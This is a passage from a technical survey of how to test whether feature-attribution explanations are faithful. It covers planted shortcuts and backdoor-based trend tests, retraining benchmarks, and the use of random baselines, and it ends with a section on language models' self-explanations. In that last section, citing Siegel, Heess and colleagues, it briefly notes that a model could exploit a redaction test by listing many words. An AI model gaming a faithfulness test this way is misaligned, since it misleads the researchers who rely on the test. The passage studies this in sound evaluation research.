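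3. Train a model. If its accuracy is well above 50%, it must be using the alteration.
4. Measure what share of the total attribution falls on the altered features.

A random explanation would give the altered features a share of the attribution equal to the share of the input they occupy. The highest possible score is close to 100%, and finding it requires no search. The altered region must include every place where an alteration could have occurred, because a model can also use the absence of an alteration, such as a watermark, as evidence.

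For the image tests, Zhou and colleagues used photographs of similar bird species and five kinds of alteration, including blur, pixel noise and watermarks. They trained 100 models and analyzed the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. None of five attribution methods consistently came close to a share of 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% where the altered region covered 40% of the image, a normalized gap of 0.48. Its success depended heavily on the kind of alteration, so a developer who did not know what to look for could not rely on it.

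Attention did much worse on text. Zhou and colleagues took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned labels at random, and changed every article to *the* in positive reviews and to *a* in negative ones. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, reached over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, a normalized gap of less than 0.01. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%, which raises the gap to only 0.03. Here the near-random result was clearly a failure of the explanation, because the model could not have reached that accuracy without using the articles.

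One likely reason is that the network mixes each word's representation with those of its neighbors before it applies attention. The model can then identify an article from the position next to it, so a high attention weight on that position does not mean that the word there mattered.

In a harder version, the result depended heavily on the training run. Zhou and colleagues tied the label only to the articles in the first half of each review. These articles made up 4.1% of the words and received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points across runs. Some models attended mainly to these articles while others largely ignored them, although all were over 97% accurate.

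Rationale models, in which one network selects words and another receives only those words, found the articles almost perfectly in the easier version. In the harder version, some also selected articles unrelated to the label. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of any explanation method on a model with a known feature before using it on the model of interest.

### Later tests with planted words

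Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a version for text that keeps most of the original data. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with synthetic examples in which special tokens determine the label. In the simplest case a single token determined the label, and in the others it depended on two tokens appearing together or on their order.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the rule. On test sets where only the planted tokens predicted the label, the BERT and LSTM models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. They compared four classes of attribution methods with random scores. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple rules, but a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Details such as whether a method explains probabilities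 or the raw outputs behind them could change the result, so a failure may be due to one configuration rather than the method in general.

Zhou and Shah ran a similar test on film reviews. They added one telling word or sentence, or replaced common words, such as articles and pronouns, according to the label. The table shows precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted, counting only as many top-ranked words as there were planted words.

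| Ranking from | Added word | Added sentence | Replaced common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gradients | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Every method beat random rankings, often by a wide margin, so the failure of attention on the beer reviews does not extend to attribution methods in general. The search has the highest comprehensiveness in the table by design, but LIME and occlusion found more of the planted sentences, so the selection that reaches the ceiling on this measure is not necessarily the most faithful explanation.

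The last column is harder to interpret. A single replaced word can reveal the label, and about 27% of the words were replaced, so the model may have relied on only a few of the replaced words. A faithful explanation would then rank the other replaced words low, which would reduce its precision. Adding up the attribution on all the replaced words, as Zhou and colleagues did with the articles, avoids this problem because the total does not depend on which of them the model used.

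A method can also pass one planted test and fail another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP could identify which of a model's internal features a known edit had changed, using 100 pairs of texts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted words and 0.52 when it removed them. Results from a planted test therefore support conclusions only about the kind of evidence that was planted.

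### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing. The theorem applies to methods with two properties, which both of these have. "Random guessing" here does not mean selecting words at random.

A method is **complete** if its attributions add up to the model's output for an input minus its average output over a set of reference inputs. For example, if the model gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and gives 0.35 to an empty text that serves as the only reference input, the attributions for the review's words must add up to 0.60.

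Suppose a model's output is a sum of functions that each use one feature. A method is **linear** if it gives each feature the same attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns whether someone who sees only the attributions can infer how the output responds when one feature changes slightly. Suppose a lender wants to know whether a small increase in an applicant's income would raise or lower the predicted risk. Any rule for answering from the attributions has one success rate for models in which the risk rises and another for models in which it falls, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. For complete and linear methods, the two rates cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, with rates of 0.5 and 0.5, and so does always answering "falls", with rates of 0 and 1.

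An example with one feature shows the idea behind the proof. Let the feature's value be 5, and let the reference inputs be 0 and 10, each with half the weight. Two models both output 0.5 at 5, 0.2 at 0 and 0.4 at 10. Between 4 and 6, one rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other falls from 0.6 to 0.4. By completeness, the feature's attribution in both models is the output at 5 minus the average output at the reference inputs, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so we can't tell from the attribution whether the output is rising or falling.

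We could also give either model any other attribution by changing its outputs at 0 and 10, without affecting its behavior near 5. The argument extends to many features if we choose models whose output depends on only one of them, because linearity then requires that feature to receive the same attribution as in the one-feature case.

The construction requires a model class rich enough to contain such functions. Neural networks generally qualify because they can represent functions made of straight segments, but linear models do not. The construction also requires features that can take many values. A feature that records only whether a word is present has two values, so the theorem does not directly cover removing whole words.

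SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to describe the result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

### Random guessing and random words

In the theorem, "random guessing" means answering a question about the model without looking at it, which is different from removing random words in a faithfulness test. SHAP can do no better than guessing on those questions and still beat random word removal. The theorem is therefore consistent with Zhou and Shah's result, in which SHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.612, compared with 0.218 for random rankings.

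The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that attributions cannot distinguish between some models in a class, but not that a particular trained model is one of them. We therefore cannot use the theorem to explain a near-random comprehensiveness score, and a good score does not refute it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in practice, with ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing, but those tests concerned single pixels, which may have had little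 influence to detect.

To avoid the theorem, *Prospector Heads* (2024) introduces an attribution method for large models that is neither complete nor linear. Lacking these properties does not guarantee an informative explanation, however. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of functions the model could be. It proves that gradients, which are not complete, are uninformative when all that is known about the model is that it is differentiable. An explanation becomes informative only with further restrictions on the model or changes to the method.

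### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, a researcher can try n random values of that feature near the original and see whether the output ever changes by more than a threshold ε. If the model ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the output does change by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, the chance of detecting it is

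1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and L = 1, five runs detect the sensitivity 92% of the time. The cost rises steeply when features have to change together. With ten features, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

With text, many questions need far fewer runs. To learn whether a prediction depends on the word *superb*, a researcher can remove the word and run the model once. To find the two words whose removal lowers the probability most, a researcher can use the same search that finds the ceiling. Zhou and Shah argue that anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality should use the search result as the explanation. This is reasonable when the question is about removing words. For finding a hidden shortcut, their tests with planted sentences favor LIME and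 occlusion in some cases, so a trial run on a similar planted shortcut is a better guide to which method to use.

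## When is the faithfulness measure itself at fault?

A faithfulness measure is at fault when it gives a high score to words the model did not rely on, or a low score to words it did. Removing words takes away evidence but also damages the text, and comprehensiveness combines both effects into a single fall in probability. The random baseline corrects for the damage only if removing random words does as much damage as removing the explanation's words, but removing random words often does more.

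### Scattered deletions leave more gaps

Deleting k random words from a text of n words leaves k(n − k + 1)/n gaps on average. Deleting 20 random words from a 100-word text leaves about 16 gaps, while deleting a 20-word phrase leaves one. The model's confidence in its prediction may drop for the text with 16 gaps even if none of the deleted words mattered.

The contrast is sharper for images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and processes each as a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches of that size. Removing 10% of its pixels at random changes about 26 of the 256 pixels in each patch, so practically no patch stays intact. A compact region of the same area can fit into about 20 patches and leave the others untouched.

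In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) found random selection doing better than real explanations, a problem they named "random dominance". In one example, removing the 20% of words that plain gradients ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72.33%. Removing the top 20% from Integrated Gradients, a very different set of words, lowered it by 72.39%, and removing a random 20% lowered it by 88.13%.

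Ten explanation methods were tested on image classifiers by removing the top 10% of features. The best methods clearly stood out on MNIST, a set of simple handwritten digits. But random selection beat most of the methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain more complex images.

He and colleagues think the cause is probably that the altered images are out-of-distribution, or unlike the model's training data. A detector for such images flagged 10% of the original CIFAR-10 test images and 64% of those with features removed. It flagged nearly 100% of the images in another test, which pastes the selected features onto a black background. These figures show that the tests produce unusual images, but not that random removal produces stranger ones than removal guided by the explanations. Checking that would require separate figures for each kind of removal, or a random control with the same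 layout as the explanation.

Removing random features can also change the model's prediction because one label is its default. He et al. saw this in malware detection, where removing a feature means setting it to zero. In Android programs, zero stands for an instruction that does nothing. Deleting parts of a malicious program can therefore make it look harmless, but deleting parts of a harmless one does not make it look malicious. A high random score on malicious programs may reflect this asymmetry rather than strange inputs.

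### Why out-of-distribution inputs distort the score

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider too weak the common objection that removal tests can't show whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. They reason that, for one trained model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced the words. A model trained on such texts might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model.

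Hase and colleagues object that the score can mislead people, who expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike the training data, the model's output also depends on the random numbers that initialized the network and on its designers' technical choices. They call such a score socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

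They illustrate this with a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask symbol, which never occurred in training. Suppose two training runs both give *superb* a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask symbol a 0.30 probability of being positive and the other 0.80. The comprehensiveness of *superb* is 0.65 in the first model and 0.15 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

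Counterfactual Training is a proposed solution that adds a damaged copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. On texts with random tokens removed, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points.

It also changed how the methods compared. The table gives sufficiency, in percentage points, for BERT models on SNLI sentence pairs. The Anchors method looks for a few words that nearly always produce the same prediction.

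| Method | Ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Lower is better, so Anchors scores better than LIME on the ordinary models and worse on those trained with Counterfactual Training. The reversal does not prove that the first ranking was wrong, because the two kinds of model may rely on different words. For the same reason, Counterfactual Training cannot fix a test of a model already in use, so developers have to train the model this way before they deploy and explain it.

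For ordinary models, Hase and colleagues recommend masking tokens or blocking the model's attention to them. They removed the same random tokens with five operators and compared the models' accuracy. Accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask symbols. With an operator that averages predictions over plausible replacement words, it was regularly more than ten points lower than with the best operator. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text is, but this last result suggests that accuracy also measures something else, because plausible words make the text natural but can change its meaning.

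In one of their comparisons, LIME had worse sufficiency than "Random Search" in nine of ten cases, by up to 21.5 points. Random Search scores many random selections, typically with a budget of 1,000 model runs, and keeps the best one. Its result is a rough estimate of the best achievable score, so this doesn't mean LIME is worse than the random baseline.

### Retraining the model after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed another way to handle unfamiliar inputs in 2019. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the highest-ranked features from every training and test input, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on inputs with gaps, any loss of accuracy should come from the missing information. If an explanation is good, deleting the features it ranks highest should cause a large loss. Many popular methods were no better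 than random selection.

This can happen even to a perfectly faithful explanation when the input contains the same evidence twice. Suppose half of a set of ten-word reviews are positive. Every positive review contains both *superb* and *excellent*, and no negative review contains either. The model relies on *superb*, gives a tiny weight to some other words and ignores *excellent*. A faithful explanation with k = 5 therefore selects *superb* and four other words, but never *excellent*.

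After these five words are removed, a new model can learn to classify every review correctly from the word *excellent*. Random selection removes both of the words that indicate a positive review from 22% of positive reviews, which then look like negative ones, so the new model's accuracy is only 89%.

| Test | Better result | Faithful explanation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove five words, keep the original model | Lower accuracy | 50% | 75% |
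| Remove five words, retrain (ROAR) | Lower accuracy | 100% | 89% |
| Keep only the five words, retrain | Higher accuracy | 100% | 89% |

ROAR ranks random words above the faithful explanation because it measures whether the data still contain enough information to predict the label, whereas the explanation describes what the original model used.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) makes this argument in general form. It says that ROAR implicitly requires an explanation to find every feature that is useful for the task. This is unrealistic because a trained model need not use all of them.

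They particularly emphasize a second cause, the sign of the attributions. Many methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted label. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so strongly negative features remain, and a retrained model can learn a great deal from them.

A feature that supports a label can receive a negative attribution. Suppose an image classifier starts with equal raw scores for *kite* and *eagle*, so each has a probability of 0.50. A curved wing adds 1 to the raw score for *kite* and 2 to the raw score for *eagle*. The probability of *kite* falls to 0.27, so an accurate attribution for that probability is negative, even though the wing is part of the kite. If ROAR leaves the wing in the picture, the retrained model can use it to recognize the bird.

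One correction is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. In an example with 90% of the features removed, this brought the retrained model's accuracy to 6% below the level for random removal, as a good explanation should. Because this correction does not solve the problem of duplicate evidence, Cai and colleagues also reverse the test and keep the highest-ranked features, as in the last row of the table above. Their fastest version retrains only the network's final layer, with a tenth of the training data and training passes, which makes it about 100 times as fast as full retraining.

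With 90% of features removed, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored below random selection under ROAR on all three small image datasets. In the tests that keep features, Integrated Gradients ranked first every time. Cai and colleagues then combined two tests that retrain only the final layer, one keeping the top-ranked features and the other removing them. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, where larger is better and random selection would score about zero.

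| Dataset and model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

These results are less conclusive than they look. For theoretical reasons, Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to win, and they took its wins as support for the new tests. When it did little better than random on the Swin transformer, they blamed the method and suggested two possible reasons. Both readings may be right, but if the expected wins count as evidence for the tests, the Swin result should count as some evidence against them.

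Full retraining has a further weakness in both directions. In the example with two telling words, an explanation that selected *excellent* and left out *superb* would also score 100% when its words are kept, even though the original model does not use *excellent*. The position of the gaps can also reveal the original model's prediction. If a worthless method keeps the first five words of every review the model classifies as positive and the last five of every other review, a new model could learn to infer the prediction from the gaps alone. Retraining only the final layer limits such learning because the rest of the network is unchanged.

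### The replacement value can decide which method wins

*Back to the Baseline* tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 image classifier, using over 2,000 images and 11 ways of replacing deleted pixels. The replacements included black, the average color, random noise and shuffled pixels. The Deletion measure, which tracks how fast the model's output falls as the highest-scored pixels are replaced, ranked the methods very differently depending on the replacement used.

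The paper proves that the problem exists even for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Replacing the first with zero changes the output by 3 and replacing the second changes it by 5, so the second matters more. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the first changes the output by 1.5 on average and adding one to the second changes it by 0.5, so the first matters more. Methods that take the feature's value into account, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, are best when features are replaced with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when noise is added.

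Both answers are valid. The first is about removing the feature and the second is about changing it slightly, so a ranking of methods means little unless it is reported with the replacement value. Something similar may explain why win rates change between *ICE*'s two operators.

A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a good measure either. The Insertion measure starts with an image filled with the replacement value and adds the highest-scored pixels first. Its rankings hardly changed with the replacement value, but 80% of its score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the Deletion score came from fairly normal images. *Back to the Baseline* concludes that Insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data.

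A good replacement value would remove all the information from the pixels it replaces and still leave an image that resembles the classifier's training data. None of the existing values did both. With many of them, the classifier confidently predicted a class even for images that contained only the replacement value. Filling the gap with realistic content fails in another way, because it can put the removed evidence back. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model will replace the snow with more snow.

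The paper's own solution is an image optimized separately for each model so that the layer before the output is inactive. This image achieved a better compromise than the existing values. Part of that success comes from how the paper measures the removal of information. It uses the strength of the model's raw outputs, which receive almost no input when the layer before them is inactive.

### Measures designed to put random selection in its place

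In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) looked for a measure that random scores could not do well on. They compared ten explanation methods with random pixel scores on three vision transformers and three image datasets. Random scores did about as well as real methods on the usual measures and beat some recent methods. One of those measures was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall during stepwise removal that Edin and colleagues normalized.

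Their example of a single bird photograph shows why. The predicted label had lost more than 0.9 of its probability by the time 30% of the pixels were gone, both for two real methods and for random scores. Wu and colleagues removed pixels in steps of 10%, so only the first two steps could separate a good explanation from a random one. The remaining steps added nearly the same amount to every score.

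Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), removes one group of pixels at a time and restores it before removing the next.

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into K groups of equal size, usually ten.
2. Replace one group with the image's average value, record the fall in probability, and repeat for each group.
3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score causes at least as large a fall, add the difference between the two total scores. Otherwise, subtract it.
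4. Divide the result by the sum of all these differences, ignoring their signs.

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20, respectively. The first group has the highest score and causes the largest fall, so its score differences from the other two, 3 and 5, count as positive. The second group has a higher score than the third but causes a smaller fall, so their difference, 2, counts as negative. The result is (3 + 5 − 2) ÷ (3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6.

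Under SaCo, random attributions averaged close to zero on all three datasets. On ImageNet with ten groups, the best method scored 0.456 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.165. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network, scored 0.012 and 0.016. Integrated Gradients ranked first of the ten methods on AOPC and two similar measures, last on a test that removes the lowest-scored pixels first, and seventh on SaCo.

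SaCo usefully avoids the problem of adding up damage over many steps, but its near-zero score for random selection follows from the formula. If the scores have nothing to do with the pixels, the higher-scored group in a pair is equally likely to cause the larger or the smaller fall, so additions and subtractions cancel out on average. The same would happen if step 2 recorded each group's brightness instead of the model's response, so a score of zero for random selection cannot show that SaCo measures faithfulness. Like comprehensiveness, SaCo can also miss duplicate evidence.

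He et al. took a different approach with three "trend tests". Two of them use a backdoor, a white square that makes the model predict a chosen label. The first test trains the backdoor into an existing model and saves copies at intervals. As the model learns to react to the square, a faithful explanation should highlight more of it. The second gives a fully trained model images in which the square is increasingly complete. The third uses no backdoor and checks whether explanations change less from one saved model to the next as training converges. Each test reports the correlation between the model's trend and the explanation's trend.

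On CIFAR-10, the average correlation over the three tests was 0.62 for Integrated Gradients and 0.71 for both occlusion and a method that combines Integrated Gradients with smoothed, squared gradients. The models in these tests were trained on images containing the square, so the test inputs were not unfamiliar to them.

A correlation does not measure scale. A method that highlights 2% of the square at first and 6% at the end can score as high as one that goes from 0% to 100%. The third test does not check whether the highlighted features matter. The tests can also give conflicting results. In He and colleagues' illustrations, plain gradients had a correlation of 0.979 on the first test and −0.880 on the second.

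### Grading a measure by its diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues define diagnosticity as the probability that a measure gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. They estimated it from 8,000 pairs of real and random explanations for each model and dataset. The table gives averages over three datasets for BERT and for a convolutional network (CNN), an older and simpler model.

| Measure | BERT | CNN | Model runs per explanation |
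|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise as more important words are added?) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between words' scores and the effect of removing them | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does removing the top word flip the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

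Even with the best measure, the random scores did equally well or better in almost a quarter of the pairs. That is tolerable when averaging over hundreds of texts, but judging a single explanation requires stronger evidence.

The 8.1% in the last row is far below what a coin toss would give, mainly because the measure often ties the two explanations rather than because it ranks them wrongly. Removing one word rarely flips the label, so both explanations usually score zero, and a tie counts as a failure. On the film-review sentences of SST, the figure for BERT was 14.8%. In Zhou and Shah's experiment on similar sentences, removing one random word flipped the label 3.4% of the time. If that rate also holds here, random scores won at most 3.4% of the pairs, and the measure was right in at least four out of five pairs that did not tie.

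Chan and colleagues also bound the error from assuming that the real explanation is more faithful than the random one. If this is true with a probability above 1 − ε, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε. The real value of ε is unknown, but if it were 0.05, the error could be almost five percentage points, more than the difference between comprehensiveness and monotonicity on either model.

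The choice of methods can also favor a measure. One method Chan and colleagues used, occlusion, scores each word by that word's own comprehensiveness. Its explanations will therefore do well on comprehensiveness whether or not the fall in probability is a good sign of importance.

### Editing a model to know the right answer

Explanations written in sentences have no scores to randomize, and random text would be too easy to spot. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) instead creates pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations by editing a model's knowledge. In one edited model Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both models answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. Causal diagnosticity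 is the share of such pairs in which a measure gives the faithful explanation the higher score.

The study tested seven faithfulness measures on two language models, Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (9 billion). The tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects of a certain kind and answering questions that require several steps of reasoning. The main experiments changed the models' beliefs by stating new facts in the prompt. All seven measures often failed to beat a random baseline.

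The design makes the task hard for several of the measures, which shorten or corrupt the model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. A measure has to detect which belief the model holds, but these depend mostly on the answer. Both explanations in the example say that Rihanna is not a singer, so both support the answer "no", and cutting either short may have much the same effect. Measures with continuous scores did better than those with only two possible scores. Ties may again be part of the reason, since Zaman and Srivastava's formula also counts them as failures.

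A near-random result here is ambiguous, as it is when testing an explanation. Either the measure failed, or the edit did not give the model the intended reason, so there was nothing to detect. Zaman and Srivastava therefore check separately how reliable the edits are.

### Breaking the circle

Researchers reason in a circle when they use random baselines to judge both the faithfulness measure and the explanation methods. If the measure and the methods share a bias, their agreement will make both appear sound.

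A measure can rank random selection below other methods without measuring faithfulness. Suppose a measure counts the content words in a rationale and never runs the model, so it has no information about what the model used. In a ten-word text with five content words, a method that always selects two content words scores 2. A random pair of words scores lower in 35 of 45 cases, so the measure has a diagnosticity of 78%, slightly higher than the 76.7% for comprehensiveness on BERT. It would put random selection last in almost any comparison.

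Avoiding this circularity requires a model for which researchers know what determines the outputs without using any explanation method. They can create one by planting features or backdoors, or by editing a model's beliefs. They can also use a model simple enough to read, such as the linear regression that Chan and colleagues suggest for future work, provided they first decide what it means for a feature to be absent.

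The false explanation in each pair should then be plausible. In the reviews with two telling words, the true explanation is *superb* and the false one is *excellent*. Both are content words that predict the label equally well, but only *superb* affects the model. The useless measure gives both words the same score. ROAR does too, because a retrained model can recover from the loss of either word. Comprehensiveness on the original model passes this test, since it is high for *superb* and zero for *excellent*. If the false explanations were random words, the test would be much easier, and the useless measure would often pass it.

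He and colleagues ran a check of this kind on photographs. They trained a classifier only on airplanes in front of a coast and cats in a bedroom. It was right 90% of the time when shown backgrounds alone and 58% when shown objects alone, where guessing would give 50%, so it relied mainly on the background. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.25 to the background region, compared with 0.81 for the combined method with smoothed, squared gradients. The trend tests had also ranked the combined method higher on this model. This agreement is independent evidence for the trend tests, but it comes from one comparison of two methods on one model.

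A faithfulness measure that works on a test model whose evidence is known to be a white square or a planted word may still fail when the evidence is spread over a whole paragraph. The test model's evidence should therefore be arranged similarly to the real model's.

A valid measure should not always put random selection last, because some explanations are worse than chance. Attention scored low in one of Chrysostomou and Aletras's out-of-domain tests, which suggests that it ranked unimportant tokens first. If it did, a good measure has to place it below random selection.

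## Do language models' own lists of important words beat random words?

Researchers can ask a chat model which words mattered for its answer, remove those words and ask again. In the best-documented case, removing the word a model names probably changes the answer more often than removing a random word, but the study does not report how often removing a random word changes it. Two older tests of models' word lists also leave random words out of their main results.

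The control matters here because a model writes its list the way it writes any other text. It may name *superb* because people usually call such words important, even if its answer didn't depend on that word. The list would then be plausible but not faithful.

### Redacting the words a model lists

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) introduces a test that needs only a model's text output. The model classifies a text, then lists the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". The researchers replace each listed word with "[REDACTED]" and ask the model to classify the text again, telling it that words may be missing and that it can answer "unknown". The list counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text.

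The second classification takes place in a new session because, in the old one, the earlier conversation rather than the missing words could change the model's answer.

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all now several generations old. The lists from the largest Llama 2 model did well on a test of whether one text implies another and on simple questions about short stories, but not on film reviews, where the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did far better than all the others. Madsen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation.

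The score from random words also depends on the model and the task. The main results do not include this score, so they cannot show whether Mistral chose better words or just gave answers that were easier to disrupt.

Mistral may also have listed more words, since the test sets no limit. Longer lists change more answers even when the words are random. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that a model could exploit this test by listing many words.

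A fair random list has to match the number of markers in each text. This number can differ from the length of the model's list, because a listed word that occurs three times may produce three markers and one that does not occur produces none.

The random list would also measure the effect of the markers themselves. A model may answer "unknown" when markers cover 12 of a review's 20 words, whichever words those are. Madsen and colleagues argue that the markers cause no problems, because results were similar when the model wrote the redacted text itself. But the results would also be similar if the markers affected the answers equally in both versions.

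### ChatGPT's lists beside LIME and occlusion

An earlier study compared a model's own choices with those of established methods. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, used 100 film-review sentences and the ChatGPT of that time. They could not see its probabilities, so they asked it to write down its confidence as a number. One prompt asked for a score for every word, and another asked only for the top words, about a fifth of the sentence. (The paper's formula for this number can never exceed one, but its example asks for three words, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

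The table shows the results when ChatGPT gave its explanation before its prediction. Every method selected the same number of words from each sentence.

| Words selected by | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's list of top words | 0.10 | 0.27 | 34% |
| ChatGPT's scores for all words | 0.11 | 0.32 | 32% |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.28 | 40% |
| Occlusion | 0.16 | 0.34 | 29% |

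Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's explanations are about as good as the established ones and take much less computation to produce. But their table has no row for random words, so we cannot tell whether any of the four selections did better than chance.

The chance level may be high. With a closely related prompt, deleting a single word left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words. In an average sentence of 18 words, only about three words affected the confidence when deleted, and deleting some of those may have raised it. Occlusion ranks words by this effect and breaks ties at random, so some of its top words were probably random choices. Doing about as well as occlusion is therefore a low standard here.

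Huang and colleagues doubt that their measures can separate good explanations from bad ones for this model. Comparing the explanations with randomly selected words would have tested that directly. A larger sample would also have helped, because a flip rate near 34% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points with 100 sentences.

### One word in a tweet

Limiting the list to one word removes the problem of length. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* did this in December 2025 with two Tulu-2 models, versions of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Its main dataset was Sentiment140, a set of tweets averaging 13 words that the models had to label positive or negative. A model named the most important word, the researchers replaced that word with "[REDACTED]", and the model classified the tweet again in a separate session.

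The study also used occlusion to find the most influential word, the one whose redaction most lowered the probability of the predicted label. The table shows how often redacting each chosen word flipped the label in 1,000 tweets.

| Word redacted | Tulu-2 7B | Tulu-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Word the model named | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Most influential word | 34.2% | 30.4% |

The 34.2% is close to the maximum possible with one word, which occlusion reaches when there are only two labels. It may differ slightly from that maximum because the search used probabilities and the test used the model's written answers.

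With three labels, redacting the most influential word may not give the ceiling. Suppose a model gives its predicted label a probability of 0.60 and the other two 0.20 each. Redacting one word changes these to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the prediction stays the same. Redacting another changes them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, which flips the prediction. The search would choose the first word, because redacting it lowers the original label's probability more, and would miss the flip.

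For Tulu-2 7B on tweets, a flip rate of 12.4% should be compared with a maximum of about 34%, not 100%, because about two thirds of the tweets had no single word that could flip the label.

The paper gives no flip rate for random words, which would be the lower end of the scale, but we can estimate it. A random word can flip the label only in the 34.2% of tweets where at least one word does so alone. In those tweets, its chance of flipping the label equals the share of words that would each do so alone. The table assumes that every tweet has 13 words.

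| Words that flip the label alone, in tweets that have any | Random flip rate | Normalized gap for the model's own word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7.9% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 10.5% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 13.2% | −0.04 |

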